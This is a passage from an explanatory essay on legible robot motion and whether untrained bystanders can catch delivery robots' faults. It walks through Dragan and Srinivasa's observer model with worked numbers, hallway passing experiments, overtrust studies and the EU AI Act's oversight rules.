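# Readable robot intent and oversight by bystanders

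## Readable intent and what it would take to oversee a robot

Delivery robots, cleaning robots and automated vehicles now work among people who did not buy them, do not operate them and have no training in dealing with them. Engineers can show these people what a machine is about to do by shaping its path so that its destination becomes obvious early, or by adding lights, text, arrows and sounds. A robot has readable intent if people can work out its next move from such cues. "Intent" here means only the goal or manoeuvre that the robot's planning software has selected, and does not imply that the robot has a mind. Readable intent may make robots easier to walk around and more comfortable to be near. It is harder to establish, and more important for safety, whether people who can read a robot can also catch its mistakes in time or simply end up trusting it more than they should.

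A delivery robot, about knee-high, is rolling along a pavement towards a kerb as a car approaches. A woman walking her dog is a few steps away. The robot slows a little, which could mean that it is stopping or just that this model slows down at kerbs. She has never seen one before, does not know which company runs it, and has perhaps two seconds to work out whether it will stop.

She is a bystander, a person near a robot who neither uses it nor has any training in dealing with it. Researchers also use the term "incidentally co-present person", which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, apply to people who had no prior intention of engaging with the robot and who owe it nothing. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), who filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport for *Walking with Robots*, point out that people in such one-off encounters rely on ordinary competence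 and general expectations because they know nothing specific about the machine. The woman at the kerb therefore has to be able to understand whatever the robot shows her without instructions.

### Legible and predictable motion

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the standard definitions of legible and predictable motion. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the robot's goal infer it quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The first inference goes from motion to goal, and the second from goal to motion. For example, someone who sees a person pour beans into a grinder concludes that the person wants coffee, while someone who already knows that the person wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder.

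A robot that moves as expected makes its goal clear only when a single goal fits the motion. Dragan and Srinivasa's main example is a robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. A straight reach is predictable, but at first it fits either object. If the hand swings wide, away from the object it is not going to take, the target becomes clear much sooner, though the path looks odd to anyone who already knew the target. They compare this with handwriting, since people write legibly for others but fall back on habit in a diary. A robot can compute legible motion from an observer model, a mathematical guess at how a person watching infers its goal.

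If the robot braked smoothly at the kerb, at the last sensible moment, its operator would find this predictable, knowing that it waits for cars. The dog walker does not know that, and for most of the approach the robot would look to her as if it were about to cross. Stopping a metre short would make its intent clearer to her. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) keeps this distinction and adds that abrupt replanning or jitter can still violate people's expectations even when the robot's goal is plain.

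Both properties concern a goal that a person infers from behaviour, not the robot's internal computation. The woman can see where the robot is heading, but not whether its camera has registered the car or how confident the software is, so she could catch only some faults. She could notice that the planner has mistaken the road for more pavement, because legible motion would take the robot clearly and early towards the wrong place. But if the planner has correctly chosen to stop and the brakes are failing, the motion looks fine until very late. Some designs are meant to show more than the goal. Yu and colleagues staged a prototype with binocular-like lenses, behind which a screen highlighted the object that the robot was supposedly unsure about. This information differs from what legible motion provides, and it takes more effort to interpret.

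### Three uses that researchers run together

Readable intent can serve coordination, reassurance, or oversight. Coordination means that people and robots get past each other without colliding or getting stuck. Reassurance means that people feel safe. Oversight means that people can notice when a robot is about to do something wrong and can change what it does in time.

Discussions of readable robot intent often fail to separate its effects on coordination from its effects on people's attitudes. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of people meeting a robot head-on in a hallway, credits legibility with improving collaboration by "reducing ambiguity and building trust". Reducing ambiguity helps people coordinate, but building trust changes their attitude, and whether that change is welcome depends on the robot. Pagliarani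 and colleagues likewise want cues to reach people early enough for them to respond, and note that the same cues affect how safe people feel.

When something goes wrong, readable intent can help with coordination but not with oversight. Suppose the woman reads correctly that the robot is about to enter the road, and steps aside to let it through. This is successful coordination, because nobody touched anybody, but it fails completely as oversight, which sometimes requires her to get in the robot's way instead of fitting in with what it is doing. Reassurance is even weaker evidence of oversight, since a pleasant chime could make her feel safe beside a robot that then drives in front of the car. A questionnaire can measure comfort, and a count of near-collisions can measure coordination, but to measure oversight, an experimenter has to give the robot a fault and see whether anyone stops it.

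The aims are also in some tension. Pagliarani and colleagues hold that a robot is not trustworthy if it "requires continuous monitoring", which is a reasonable standard for a machine on a busy pavement. But oversight requires somebody to watch, and as robots get better at meeting that standard, fewer people will be watching when one fails.

### The five steps of oversight

For a bystander to stop a fault, five things have to happen in order:

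1. **Notice.** The bystander sees or hears the robot and picks up its signal.
2. **Read the intent.** The bystander works out what the robot is about to do.
3. **Judge it wrong.** The bystander recognises that the robot should not do it.
4. **Act.** The bystander does something that could change the outcome, such as pressing a button, shouting or blocking the path.
5. **The robot responds.** The machine, or whoever controls it, changes course soon enough to matter.

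This follows fairly closely the preconditions that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out for professional overseers of AI systems. The right information must be available, and the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly and be able to act. The intervention must also be feasible in the situation. For bystanders, it helps to split interpretation into reading and judging, because a person can get one right and the other wrong. The dog walker may see that the robot is going to cross but wrongly assume that it has detected the car.

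Oversight can fail at any step. People looking at their phones may miss a signal, and a curved path or a coloured lamp is no use to someone who cannot see it. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments around service robots, treats conveying the robot's intent to this group as a separate design problem. People who judge a robot soundly may also fail to act on that judgement. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they carried out most of its requests anyway, including ones that damaged property or leaked information. The pressure to go along is probably stronger in an experiment than on a street, but the result is still a warning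 that bystanders may comply with a robot despite their doubts about it.

As an illustration, if each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If bystanders read the robot's intent perfectly but the other four steps stayed at 80%, the success rate would rise only to 41%. For the chain to succeed nine times in ten, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. If the robot cannot respond to bystanders, the chain always fails, however clear the robot's signals are.

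The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. A distracted person is likely to both notice and act late. A clear signal could also improve one step and worsen the next. Suppose a confident-looking display raises correct reading from 80% to 95% but makes people less inclined to suspect a mistake, so that correct judgement falls from 80% to 60%. The chain then succeeds 29% of the time, slightly less often than without the display. Only experiments can settle whether real signals have that effect.

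### Calibrated trust and overtrust

The fall in judgement in that example is a matter of trust. Aroyo and colleagues use Lee and See's common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when a person relies on a machine as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. Overtrust is relying on it more than that. Aroyo and colleagues also quote Wagner and colleagues, who say that an overtrusting person underestimates how likely the robot is to fail, how bad the failure would be, or both.

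Trust should match how reliable a robot is in the situation at hand. If a robot stops correctly at 99 kerbs out of 100 in dry weather but at 85 out of 100 in heavy rain (both numbers are invented), someone who relies on it equally in both conditions overtrusts it in the rain. A bystander has almost no way of learning about this difference, since she may have watched only three robots stop at three kerbs, all on sunny days. Too little trust is also a problem, because a person who jumps in front of a robot that was about to wait, or halts one halfway across a road, may create the danger she meant to prevent.

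Overtrust differs from complacency, which is a lapse in vigilance. An overtrusting bystander may watch a robot closely but still fail to recognize that its action is wrong, because they credit it with an ability it lacks. Brighter signals might therefore reduce complacency without reducing overtrust. Seeing a robot fail does not reliably reduce overtrust either. In an emergency staged by Robinette and colleagues, which Aroyo and colleagues cite, participants still tended to follow a robot that had already behaved faultily rather than the emergency signs.

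Pagliarani and colleagues separate trust, which is a state of the person, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the robot in its setting. They use "trustworthiness" to mean how far the robot's body, behaviour and cues support appropriate reliance by bystanders as well as users. A cue that raises trust without changing the robot's reliability does not make the robot more trustworthy in this sense.

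### The overseer in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act describes in detail the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, and they have little in common with the woman with the dog. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be in a position to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override it, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

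Neither article's requirements apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. Under the same regulation, neither article will apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add a set of the Act's requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26, to EU machinery law by 2 August 2028. A pavement delivery robot probably counts as machinery, so for such robots the Act's overseer is better treated as a standard of comparison than as a coming legal duty.

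Oversight is a demanding standard. Gaube and colleagues write that human oversight "does not arise incidentally". Somebody has to assign the role and train the person who fills it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human "on the loop" from a human overseer. A human is on the loop if the system runs without them but they could step in and change the result. The dog walker may well qualify, since she could put her foot in front of the robot. A human overseer must also be "systematically prepared" to monitor and intervene, and she is not. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) list four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Readable intent improves the dog walker's epistemic access, but it doesn't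 give her power over the robot or a duty to use any power she has.

### Many eyes, little power

The argument for still relying on bystanders is that they are already there. Yu and colleagues observe that urban robots often run unsupervised, with no human partner to turn to when the software is unsure, and passers-by have already freed stuck robots without being asked. A person on the pavement may see or hear a car that the robot's camera missed. Having more bystanders could also help. If one bystander has a 33% chance of stopping a fault, three who act independently have a combined chance of 70%.

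That sum is valid only if the bystanders fail for separate reasons, and often they would not. If there is no stop control, all thirty people in a crowd lack one. People in a group may also leave the job to each other; Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this even between two formally designated overseers of a hiring system. Bystanders may also pay little attention. In the field study by Yu and colleagues, most people walked past the robot without taking much notice.

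Yu and colleagues describe an incident from September 2022 in which a delivery robot paused at police tape and then drove into a crime scene, confusing onlookers. A video of it spread widely and raised public doubts about the technology. The onlookers could tell that something was wrong, and the publicity may have led to changes later. Baum and Laux would class such a correction as asynchronous, because it alters future behaviour and not the decision in progress. It is worth having, but it would not help bystanders during the incident itself.

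Readable intent could lead people to trust a robot without giving them any power over it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. With robots in public, both operators and passers-by could be subject to this illusion. An operator might count passers-by as a layer of safety even though they have no button to press and no number to call. Passers-by might see that a robot signals clearly and moves without hesitation, and assume that somebody else is watching it.

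## How a robot computes motion that shows its goal

Reading the robot's intent is the only one of the five steps of oversight that roboticists have modelled mathematically. Much of the later work builds on the observer model that Dragan and Srinivasa published in 2013 and 2014. They developed it for a robot reaching across a table in front of one attentive person, a setting very different from a pavement.

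### From a path to a probability

The model starts with what the watcher expects. Dragan and Srinivasa draw on the psychologists Gergely and Csibra, who argue that people, even infants, interpret actions as efficient means to a goal. Other experiments suggest that infants interpret robots in the same way. The model expresses efficiency as a cost, C, which the robot can calculate for any path. In the simplest case, the cost is the path's length, so the watcher expects the robot to head straight for its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's examples use squared speed added up over the path, which also favours smooth, direct motion. C represents what the watcher thinks is efficient, which need not be what is efficient for the motors.

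Nobody is astonished by a path that runs a centimetre off the best one. The model therefore allows every path but makes costly ones exponentially less likely:

P(path) ∝ exp(−C[path])

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7.

The watcher has seen only the beginning of the path, from the starting point S to the robot's current position Q, and is trying to work out the goal G. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal:

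P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) · P(G)

P(G) is the prior, meaning how likely the watcher thought each goal was before the robot moved. The other factor is the probability of seeing this beginning if the robot were heading for G. Dragan and Srinivasa define it as a ratio: the total probability of all paths from S to G that begin in the observed way, divided by the total probability of all paths from S to G. A robot can rarely add up every possible path, so they approximate each total by its cheapest path. For costs such as squared speed this is accurate up to a constant. The result is:

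P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) · exp(−C[path so far] − V(Q→G)) / exp(−V(S→G)) · P(G)

Here V(Q→G) is the lowest cost of any path from the robot's current position to the goal, and V(S→G) is the lowest cost from the start. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the candidate goals add up to 1. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G by way of the observed path with the cost of going there directly, so a goal is probable if the observed path adds little to the cost of reaching it.

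The cost already spent, C[path so far], is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. This leaves V(S→G) − V(Q→G), the progress the robot has made towards each goal. Oddly, this means only the current position counts. A robot that drove directly to Q and one that wandered there would give the modelled watcher the same information, although a real person would probably find the wandering suspicious.

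### A worked example

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and is heading for (1, 4). The only other possible goal is (−1, 4), and the two goals are equally likely beforehand. A path's cost is 5 times its length. The goals are equally far from the start, so the watcher only has to compare the remaining costs. If D is the remaining cost to the wrong goal minus the remaining cost to the true one, the probability of the true goal is 1 / (1 + exp(−D)).

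The robot could take the straight path, or it could first go diagonally to (1, 1) and then straight up to its goal.

| | Straight path, at (0.25, 1) | Bent path, at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining cost to the true goal | 15.46 | 15.00 |
| Remaining cost to the other goal | 16.25 | 18.03 |
| Difference D | 0.79 | 3.03 |
| Probability of the true goal | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Length of the whole path | 4.12 | 4.41 |

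A quarter of the way along the straight path, at (0.25, 1), the watcher still does little better than guessing. On the bent path, the probability of the true goal reaches 0.95 at (1, 1), and the whole path is only about 7% longer. A robot on the straight path would not reach 0.95 until it had covered about 60% of the distance. This comparison slightly favors the bent path, because (1, 1) is farther from the start than (0.25, 1). At equal speed, the robot on the bent path would be only at about (0.73, 0.73) when the other robot reached its quarter mark, but the probability of the true goal would already be 0.89.

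The bend makes the motion less predictable. The bent path's cost is about 1.46 higher than the straight path's, so someone who already knew the goal would consider the bent path only about a quarter as likely (exp(−1.46) ≈ 0.23).

### Finding the best path

A planner needs a single number with which to compare whole paths. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), use a weighted average of the true goal's probability over the duration of the motion:

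Legibility = ∫ P(R | path up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

R is the goal the planner has selected. The weight f(t) is larger early in the motion because a watcher gains little from learning the goal when the robot has nearly arrived. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the total duration. With this weight and constant speed, the straight path in the example scores about 0.74 and the bent one about 0.86.

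The bent path was an arbitrary choice, and the planner can usually find a better one. It starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the score fastest:

new path = old path + (1/η) · M⁻¹ · (gradient of the score)

The number η sets the size of each change, and M spreads the change along the path so that the motion stays smooth. With two goals side by side, the path gradually bulges away from the wrong one. Animators have long used this kind of exaggeration to make a character's action clear. Here the exaggeration emerged from maximising the score, without Dragan and Srinivasa programming it in.

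How far the path bulges depends on the scene. The planner exaggerates more when goals are close together. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the ordinary straight one, because curving to either side would suggest a neighbouring goal. The planner may also steer the robot closer to an obstacle than a watcher would expect, because that makes the goals easier to tell apart. The score can keep rising as the path becomes stranger, so Dragan and Srinivasa cap the path's cost.

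Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to check the model's scores against people's judgements. The participants watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects along either a predictable or a legible path. Those in the legibility part of the study stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. Wrong guesses scored 0, and correct guesses scored more the earlier they came. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The model correctly predicted which path people would read sooner, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in participants' scores. The model's own scores for HERB's two paths were also close (0.67 and 0.63). The videos ran slowly and the participants had nothing else to do, so the advantage of legible paths could well be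 smaller for someone walking past.

### The watcher's viewpoint

The original model assumes that the watcher knows exactly where the robot is in three dimensions. A hand that swings to the right is easy to read from across the table, but someone standing beside the robot can barely see the swing. To account for this, the planner in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) projects the path and the goals onto the flat image that the watcher would see and measures the cost there, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Seen from the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher in the image, so the robot swings its hand upwards to indicate that bottle. This upward swing is less legible to an observer who sees the whole scene.

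They also extended the model to cases where something hides part of the robot's path. While the robot is out of sight, the modelled watcher estimates its position from the time that has passed. Nothing the robot does there can change the watcher's conclusion, so the planner exaggerates the motion only where the robot is visible and takes a direct route behind the obstruction. In one test, the hidden area had a small window. The planner sent a simulated robot past the window, and people gave correct answers earlier and with more confidence than for a path planned as if everything were visible.

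The results for a simulated robot arm were less encouraging. Taking the observer's viewpoint into account raised the share of correct guesses from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from choosing between two bottles at random. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that changing the arm's motion may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

Most pavement robots have neither. A wheeled robot can exaggerate its motion only along the ground, so a swerve that is obvious to a person ahead of it may be hard to see from the side. A person beside the robot has a better view of its braking. A planner could average the legibility score over everyone nearby, but the resulting path would probably be less legible to each person than one planned for that person alone.

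### Learning the observer model

In all these versions, researchers write the observer model by hand. Robots can also learn from people's reactions. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (2017), Busch and colleagues had a humanoid robot reach for one of several coloured buttons while a person tried to press a button of the same colour as early as possible. The robot received a reward when the pair finished quickly and correctly. Over repeated trials its movements became more legible, without it being given a model of the observer. The experiments involved 30 people, and motion optimised for one person was also easier for others to read. This matters for bystanders, since a delivery robot can't practise with each person it will meet. But it still has to practise with someone, and a pavement is a poor place to do so, because learning by trial and error involves making movements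 that people misread.

In *SLOT-V*, Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) propose learning the observer model separately from the motion. Their neural network rates how strongly each position on a path suggests a given goal. Adding up the ratings gives each goal a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. An engineer could show people parts of many paths, record how often they guess each goal, and adjust the network until its probabilities match those frequencies. The planner could then use the trained network in new scenes.

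Wallkötter and colleagues have not yet done this with people. They trained SLOT-V on simulated paths labelled by four existing hand-made scores, including Dragan and Srinivasa's. The network reproduced Dragan and Srinivasa's score with about 94% accuracy on new paths, and about 92% in scenes with numbers of goals that were not in its training data. So it can imitate the older models, but we cannot tell from these results whether it would predict people any better. It needed about 10,000 different examples to reach 80% accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many for people to label by hand.

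Newer systems generate legible paths with diffusion models, neural networks that refine random noise step by step into a usable path. One of them, Legibility Diffuser, imitates the most legible examples in a set of demonstrations. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) criticises such systems for aiming only at the most legible path, and instead seeks to control how expressive the motion is. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), Legibility Diffuser also ignores how ambiguous the scene is and requires engineers to set its guidance strength by hand. Both papers start from Dragan and Srinivasa's distinction between legible and predictable motion.

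### Signalling a side instead of a destination

Two people who meet in a corridor need to know on which side to pass, not where the other is going. If the robot's possible destinations are the two ends of the corridor, the most efficient path is already the most legible one, so the original model gives the robot no reason to turn aside from an oncoming person.

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* keeps the model's logic but replaces destinations with passing sides. One version places imaginary goals to the left and right of the corridor's end and makes the robot's motion legible with respect to them. The robot can also change its choice during the encounter. It uses the pedestrian's current velocity to predict which side they are likely to take, then signals the other one. Another version, Social Momentum, uses no imaginary goals. It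 calculates the direction in which the robot and the pedestrian are turning around each other and favours motion that strengthens the turn.

The controller recalculates its motion 20 times a second and looks three seconds ahead. It adds a reward for legibility to the usual penalties for collisions and delay, so an engineer can adjust how much efficiency the robot gives up to be clear. In the accompanying hallway experiments, people moved more smoothly when the robot signalled a side than when it signalled a destination.

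This suits pavements better, but it changes what the bystander learns. If the robot clearly signals that it will pass the woman with the dog on her left, she can get round it more easily, but she does not learn that it is about to enter the road. The passing side may be all she needs for coordination, but to catch the fault she needs to know the robot's destination, or at least its next manoeuvre. A robot could try to show both, but it would have to do so in the same few metres of motion.

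### How well the models predict people

Researchers usually present a new model with an experiment in which it beats an older one. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) points out two problems with this. Comparing every pair of ten models would take 45 experiments, and each experiment typically tests a single movement between two fixed points, which gives little evidence about the rest of the robot's workspace.

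To separate the paths from the scoring methods, they designed a set of robot arm movements by hand, asked people to guess the target from partial videos, and used the share of correct guesses as the standard. They then scored the same videos with ten methods from six papers and checked how well each method's ranking agreed with people's performance. In the main study, 640 people watched a real arm reach for one of three objects. Each person saw one of eight movements at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. A smaller study with 102 people used two simulated movements, each cut off halfway and shown from one of three angles.

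In the main study, most correlations between the methods' scores and people's guesses were around 0.5 in size, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The method of Busch and colleagues did much better, but it calculates its score from people's guesses, so a high correlation is expected. Several methods based on reinforcement learning had negative correlations because they penalise long paths, and the longer clips in this test showed more of the movement and were easier to guess. The link between clip length and ease of guessing probably also raised the correlations of some other methods, because any score that rises as the robot gets closer to its target will match people's guesses to some extent.

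Dragan and Srinivasa's score did about as well as most of the others in the main study, but its correlation was negative in the smaller one, where it wrongly rated the straighter movement as more legible. I would not read much into that reversal, since it depends on the order of just two movements. The smaller study gives better evidence that the viewing angle matters. People's success changed with the angle, but most of the models gave the same movement the same score from every side.

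Wallkötter and colleagues recommend a method by Bodden and colleagues that uses the angle between the gripper's direction of movement and the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula leaves out this direction because its probabilities depend only on the current position. That may partly explain why the two methods ranked differently, though the comparison was not designed to explain this. Wallkötter and colleagues also used each model's published settings, and some models might have done better after tuning. All ten models were for robot arms, so the ranking does not carry over to robots that drive among pedestrians.

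### Assumptions that fail on a street

The model needs a complete list of the goals that a watcher might have in mind. On a table, the list is the set of objects, but on a pavement it would include every doorway, side street and waiting place that a passer-by could think of. In the worked example, suppose the engineers overlooked a shop door at (3, 4), and a real watcher considers all three goals equally likely. The exaggerated path, which made the goal clear to the modelled watcher, would mislead this one. When the robot reached the bend at (1, 1), the watcher would give the shop door a probability of 0.79 and the true goal only 0.20. A quarter of the way along the straight path, the watcher would have given the true goal 0.49.

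The watcher's prior beliefs cause a related problem that is worse for oversight. If the watcher starts out giving the true goal a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the bent path raises it to only 0.70 at the bend, and the straight path to 0.20 at the quarter mark. Faults often involve unexpected goals, such as a delivery robot heading into moving traffic. According to the model, people will therefore be slowest to read the robot's intent in some of the cases where they most need to. The model also does not include the possibility that the robot is malfunctioning and has no sensible goal, which a bystander would have to consider to catch a fault.

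Another assumption is that the watcher pays attention from the start. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* represents inattention by dividing the cost by a number, λ. As λ grows, the watcher's probabilities get closer to those of a random guess. The factor of 5 in the worked example corresponds to λ = 0.2. With λ = 1, the probability of the true goal falls from 0.69 to 0.54 on the straight path and from 0.95 to 0.65 on the bent one, so the bend still helps but no longer makes the goal obvious.

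For someone who starts watching late, the legible path can be slightly harder to read than the ordinary one, because the score gives most weight to the beginning and the planner puts most of its exaggeration there. Suppose someone first notices the robot at (1, 1), considers both goals equally likely, and watches it drive to (1, 2). The model predicts that she will assign the true goal a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.98 for someone who watched from the start. If she had instead watched a robot on the straight path drive from (0.25, 1) to (0.5, 2), the probability would have been 0.80. A real person would probably also notice that the robot on the legible path was already lined up with one of the goals, which would reduce the disadvantage.

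Finally, the watcher and the robot's designers have to agree about what counts as efficient, and Dragan and Srinivasa found that they may not. In their study, people did not expect HERB's supposedly predictable reach any more than its legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One person thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn a particular person's expectations from demonstrations, or that people could become familiar with how the robot moves. Both require repeated contact, but the woman with the dog has about two seconds, and she may not know that the robot is taking a roundabout route because it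 cannot climb the kerb.

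## What readable motion costs and where it fails

A robot that bends its path to show where it is going travels further than it needs to. In the worked example, the detour was small. The robot could make its goal clearer by swinging wider, but the extra distance grows quickly. The table compares three paths from the same example. All three turn towards the goal at the same height, but at different distances to the side.

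| Turning point | Probability of the true goal there | Extra length over the straight path | Likelihood of the path, compared with the straight one, to someone who knows the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.95 | 7% | about 1/4 |
| (2, 1) | 0.995 | 31% | about 1/590 |
| (3, 1) | 0.999 | 64% | about 1/550,000 |

Doubling the width of the swing adds less than five percentage points of confidence, makes the detour more than four times as long, and produces a path that nobody would expect.

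### When exaggeration stops helping

The legibility score doesn't limit how far a planner can exaggerate a robot's path. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with two goals and a cost based on squared speed, pushing the path further from the wrong goal always raises the score. If the curve becomes too wide, a real watcher, unlike the modelled one, may decide that the robot is broken or is doing something else entirely.

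Their remedy is a "trust region", which limits the planner to paths whose cost stays below a ceiling:

C[path] ≤ β

Inside this region, the planner maximises legibility as before. The region's name refers to trust in the observer model, which Dragan and Srinivasa rely on only for reasonably ordinary paths, not to people's trust in the robot. In the worked example, the straight path has a cost of 20.6 and the three bent paths have costs of 22.1, 27.0 and 33.8, so a limit of 25 would allow only the gentlest bend.

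To find where to set the ceiling, they made seven videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. One showed the predictable path, and the other six used values of β that doubled from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people online and kept 297 responses. Each person watched one video, slowed to 28 seconds, and stopped it when they recognised the goal. Quick correct answers scored highest. Scores rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off, and every path with β of 20 or more scored better than the predictable one. β explained about 20% of the variation in scores, a much stronger effect than in their comparison of one legible and one predictable path.

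Dragan and Srinivasa expected scores to fall at the highest values of β, but they found no significant drop. The distribution of answers suggested that the score barely measured the middle of the path, because people who saw a very wide curve either answered almost at once or waited until the dot had nearly arrived. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path, named the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence was higher at β = 40 than at β = 320. (The paper prints the p-value as 0.45, which would mean no reliable difference, but the accompanying test statistic fits 0.045.) People who saw the β = 320 path were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

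That last result matters for oversight because bystanders should conclude that some faulty robots aren't going anywhere sensible. If a working robot exaggerates its motion so much that it gives the same impression, bystanders will either raise false alarms or learn to ignore strange movements.

The best value of β in this experiment can't be used to set the ceiling for a delivery robot, because β depends on the cost function and the size of the scene. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning it from the person watching or setting it according to how ambiguous the scene is, but only the second is practical with strangers. The kind of body that is moving probably matters too. In their earlier comparison, legible motion helped less when a human reached, and they suggest that people lose confidence quickly when a human moves even slightly oddly.

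### Passing a robot in a hallway

The people in these studies watched a screen, so no robot was coming towards them. For *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Pranav Goyal, Andrew Stratton and Christoforos Mavrogiannis of the University of Michigan put people in a robot's path, in a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long that they built out of room dividers. In the first of two experiments, 45 people from the university walked up and down the hallway, placing stickers on an easel at each end, while a wheeled robot drove towards them head-on.

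Each participant encountered the robot under five controllers. One signalled the robot's destination. Another signalled a passing side, which the researchers assigned at random and kept fixed for the encounter. A third signalled a passing side but updated it as the person moved. The fourth was Social Momentum, which strengthens whichever passing direction is already emerging, and the fifth had no legibility term.

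The researchers tracked how abruptly people changed speed and asked them to rate the robot. Afterwards, they treated the conflict as over once the predicted gap between person and robot had settled above 0.8 metres, and calculated how long before the closest approach this happened. Finally, they estimated the robot's share of the avoidance.

| Controller | Rated competence (out of 9) | Conflict over before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding |
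|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Passing side, updated | 5.66 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Passing side, fixed | 5.05 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No legibility term | 5.05 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 s | 9% |

People moved more smoothly with all three controllers that signalled a side than with the other two. Signalling the destination did not help, which is unsurprising because the destination is obvious in a hallway. Participants complained that this robot "ignored my location" and found it more demanding and frustrating than the two adaptive controllers.

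Part of the improvement may have come from the robot accommodating people rather than from its motion being easier to read. The two adaptive controllers did both, because they responded to where the person was going. The fixed-side controller helps separate these effects because it often chose the less preferred side. Only 51% of its encounters ended on the side people usually preferred, compared with 76% when the robot had no legibility term. Conflicts still ended earlier, so committing to a side early seems to help even when people usually prefer the other side. But people rated this robot as no more competent than the one without a legibility term.

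The experiment is stronger evidence for smoother passing than for better understanding of the robot. A swerving robot widens the predicted gap even if the person ignores it. When the researchers asked people whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot was going, the answers did not differ significantly between controllers.

Even the best result left people only 1.63 seconds before their closest approach to the robot. People walked at about 1.1 metres per second and the robot's top speed was 0.33, so they were a little over 2 metres apart at that point. That is enough time to sidestep, but a bystander who also had to recognise a fault and find a way to stop the robot would probably need longer.

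### What distraction did to the benefit

The second experiment repeated the task with 45 new participants, who listened to a spoken passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. It tested only Social Momentum, the updated passing-side controller and the controller with no legibility term. The distraction worked, with participants reporting about twice the mental demand of the first group and walking about 14% more slowly.

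Goyal and colleagues predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones. They found no evidence of this, nor any sign that distraction removed the benefit. Conflicts ended 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum and 1.78 seconds before it with the updated passing side, but only 0.81 seconds before it without legibility. Social Momentum also made people's walking significantly smoother. The comparison between attentive and distracted people is fairly weak because they were in separate groups, and finding no difference does not show that the benefit was equal.

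Attentive participants rated the adaptive robots as more competent than the one without legibility, but distracted participants rated all three about the same. The researchers suggest that people busy with something else may respond to motion at the edge of their attention without consciously working out what it means.

This is good for coordination, since a person on the phone may step the right way without thinking about it. It is less encouraging for oversight, because people who hardly notice how a robot is moving are unlikely to ask whether it should be moving that way. The robot in these experiments was slow and gave people no reason to suspect a fault, so we can't infer from the results how distracted people would respond to a faster robot that was malfunctioning.

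### Signalling too early, and around corners

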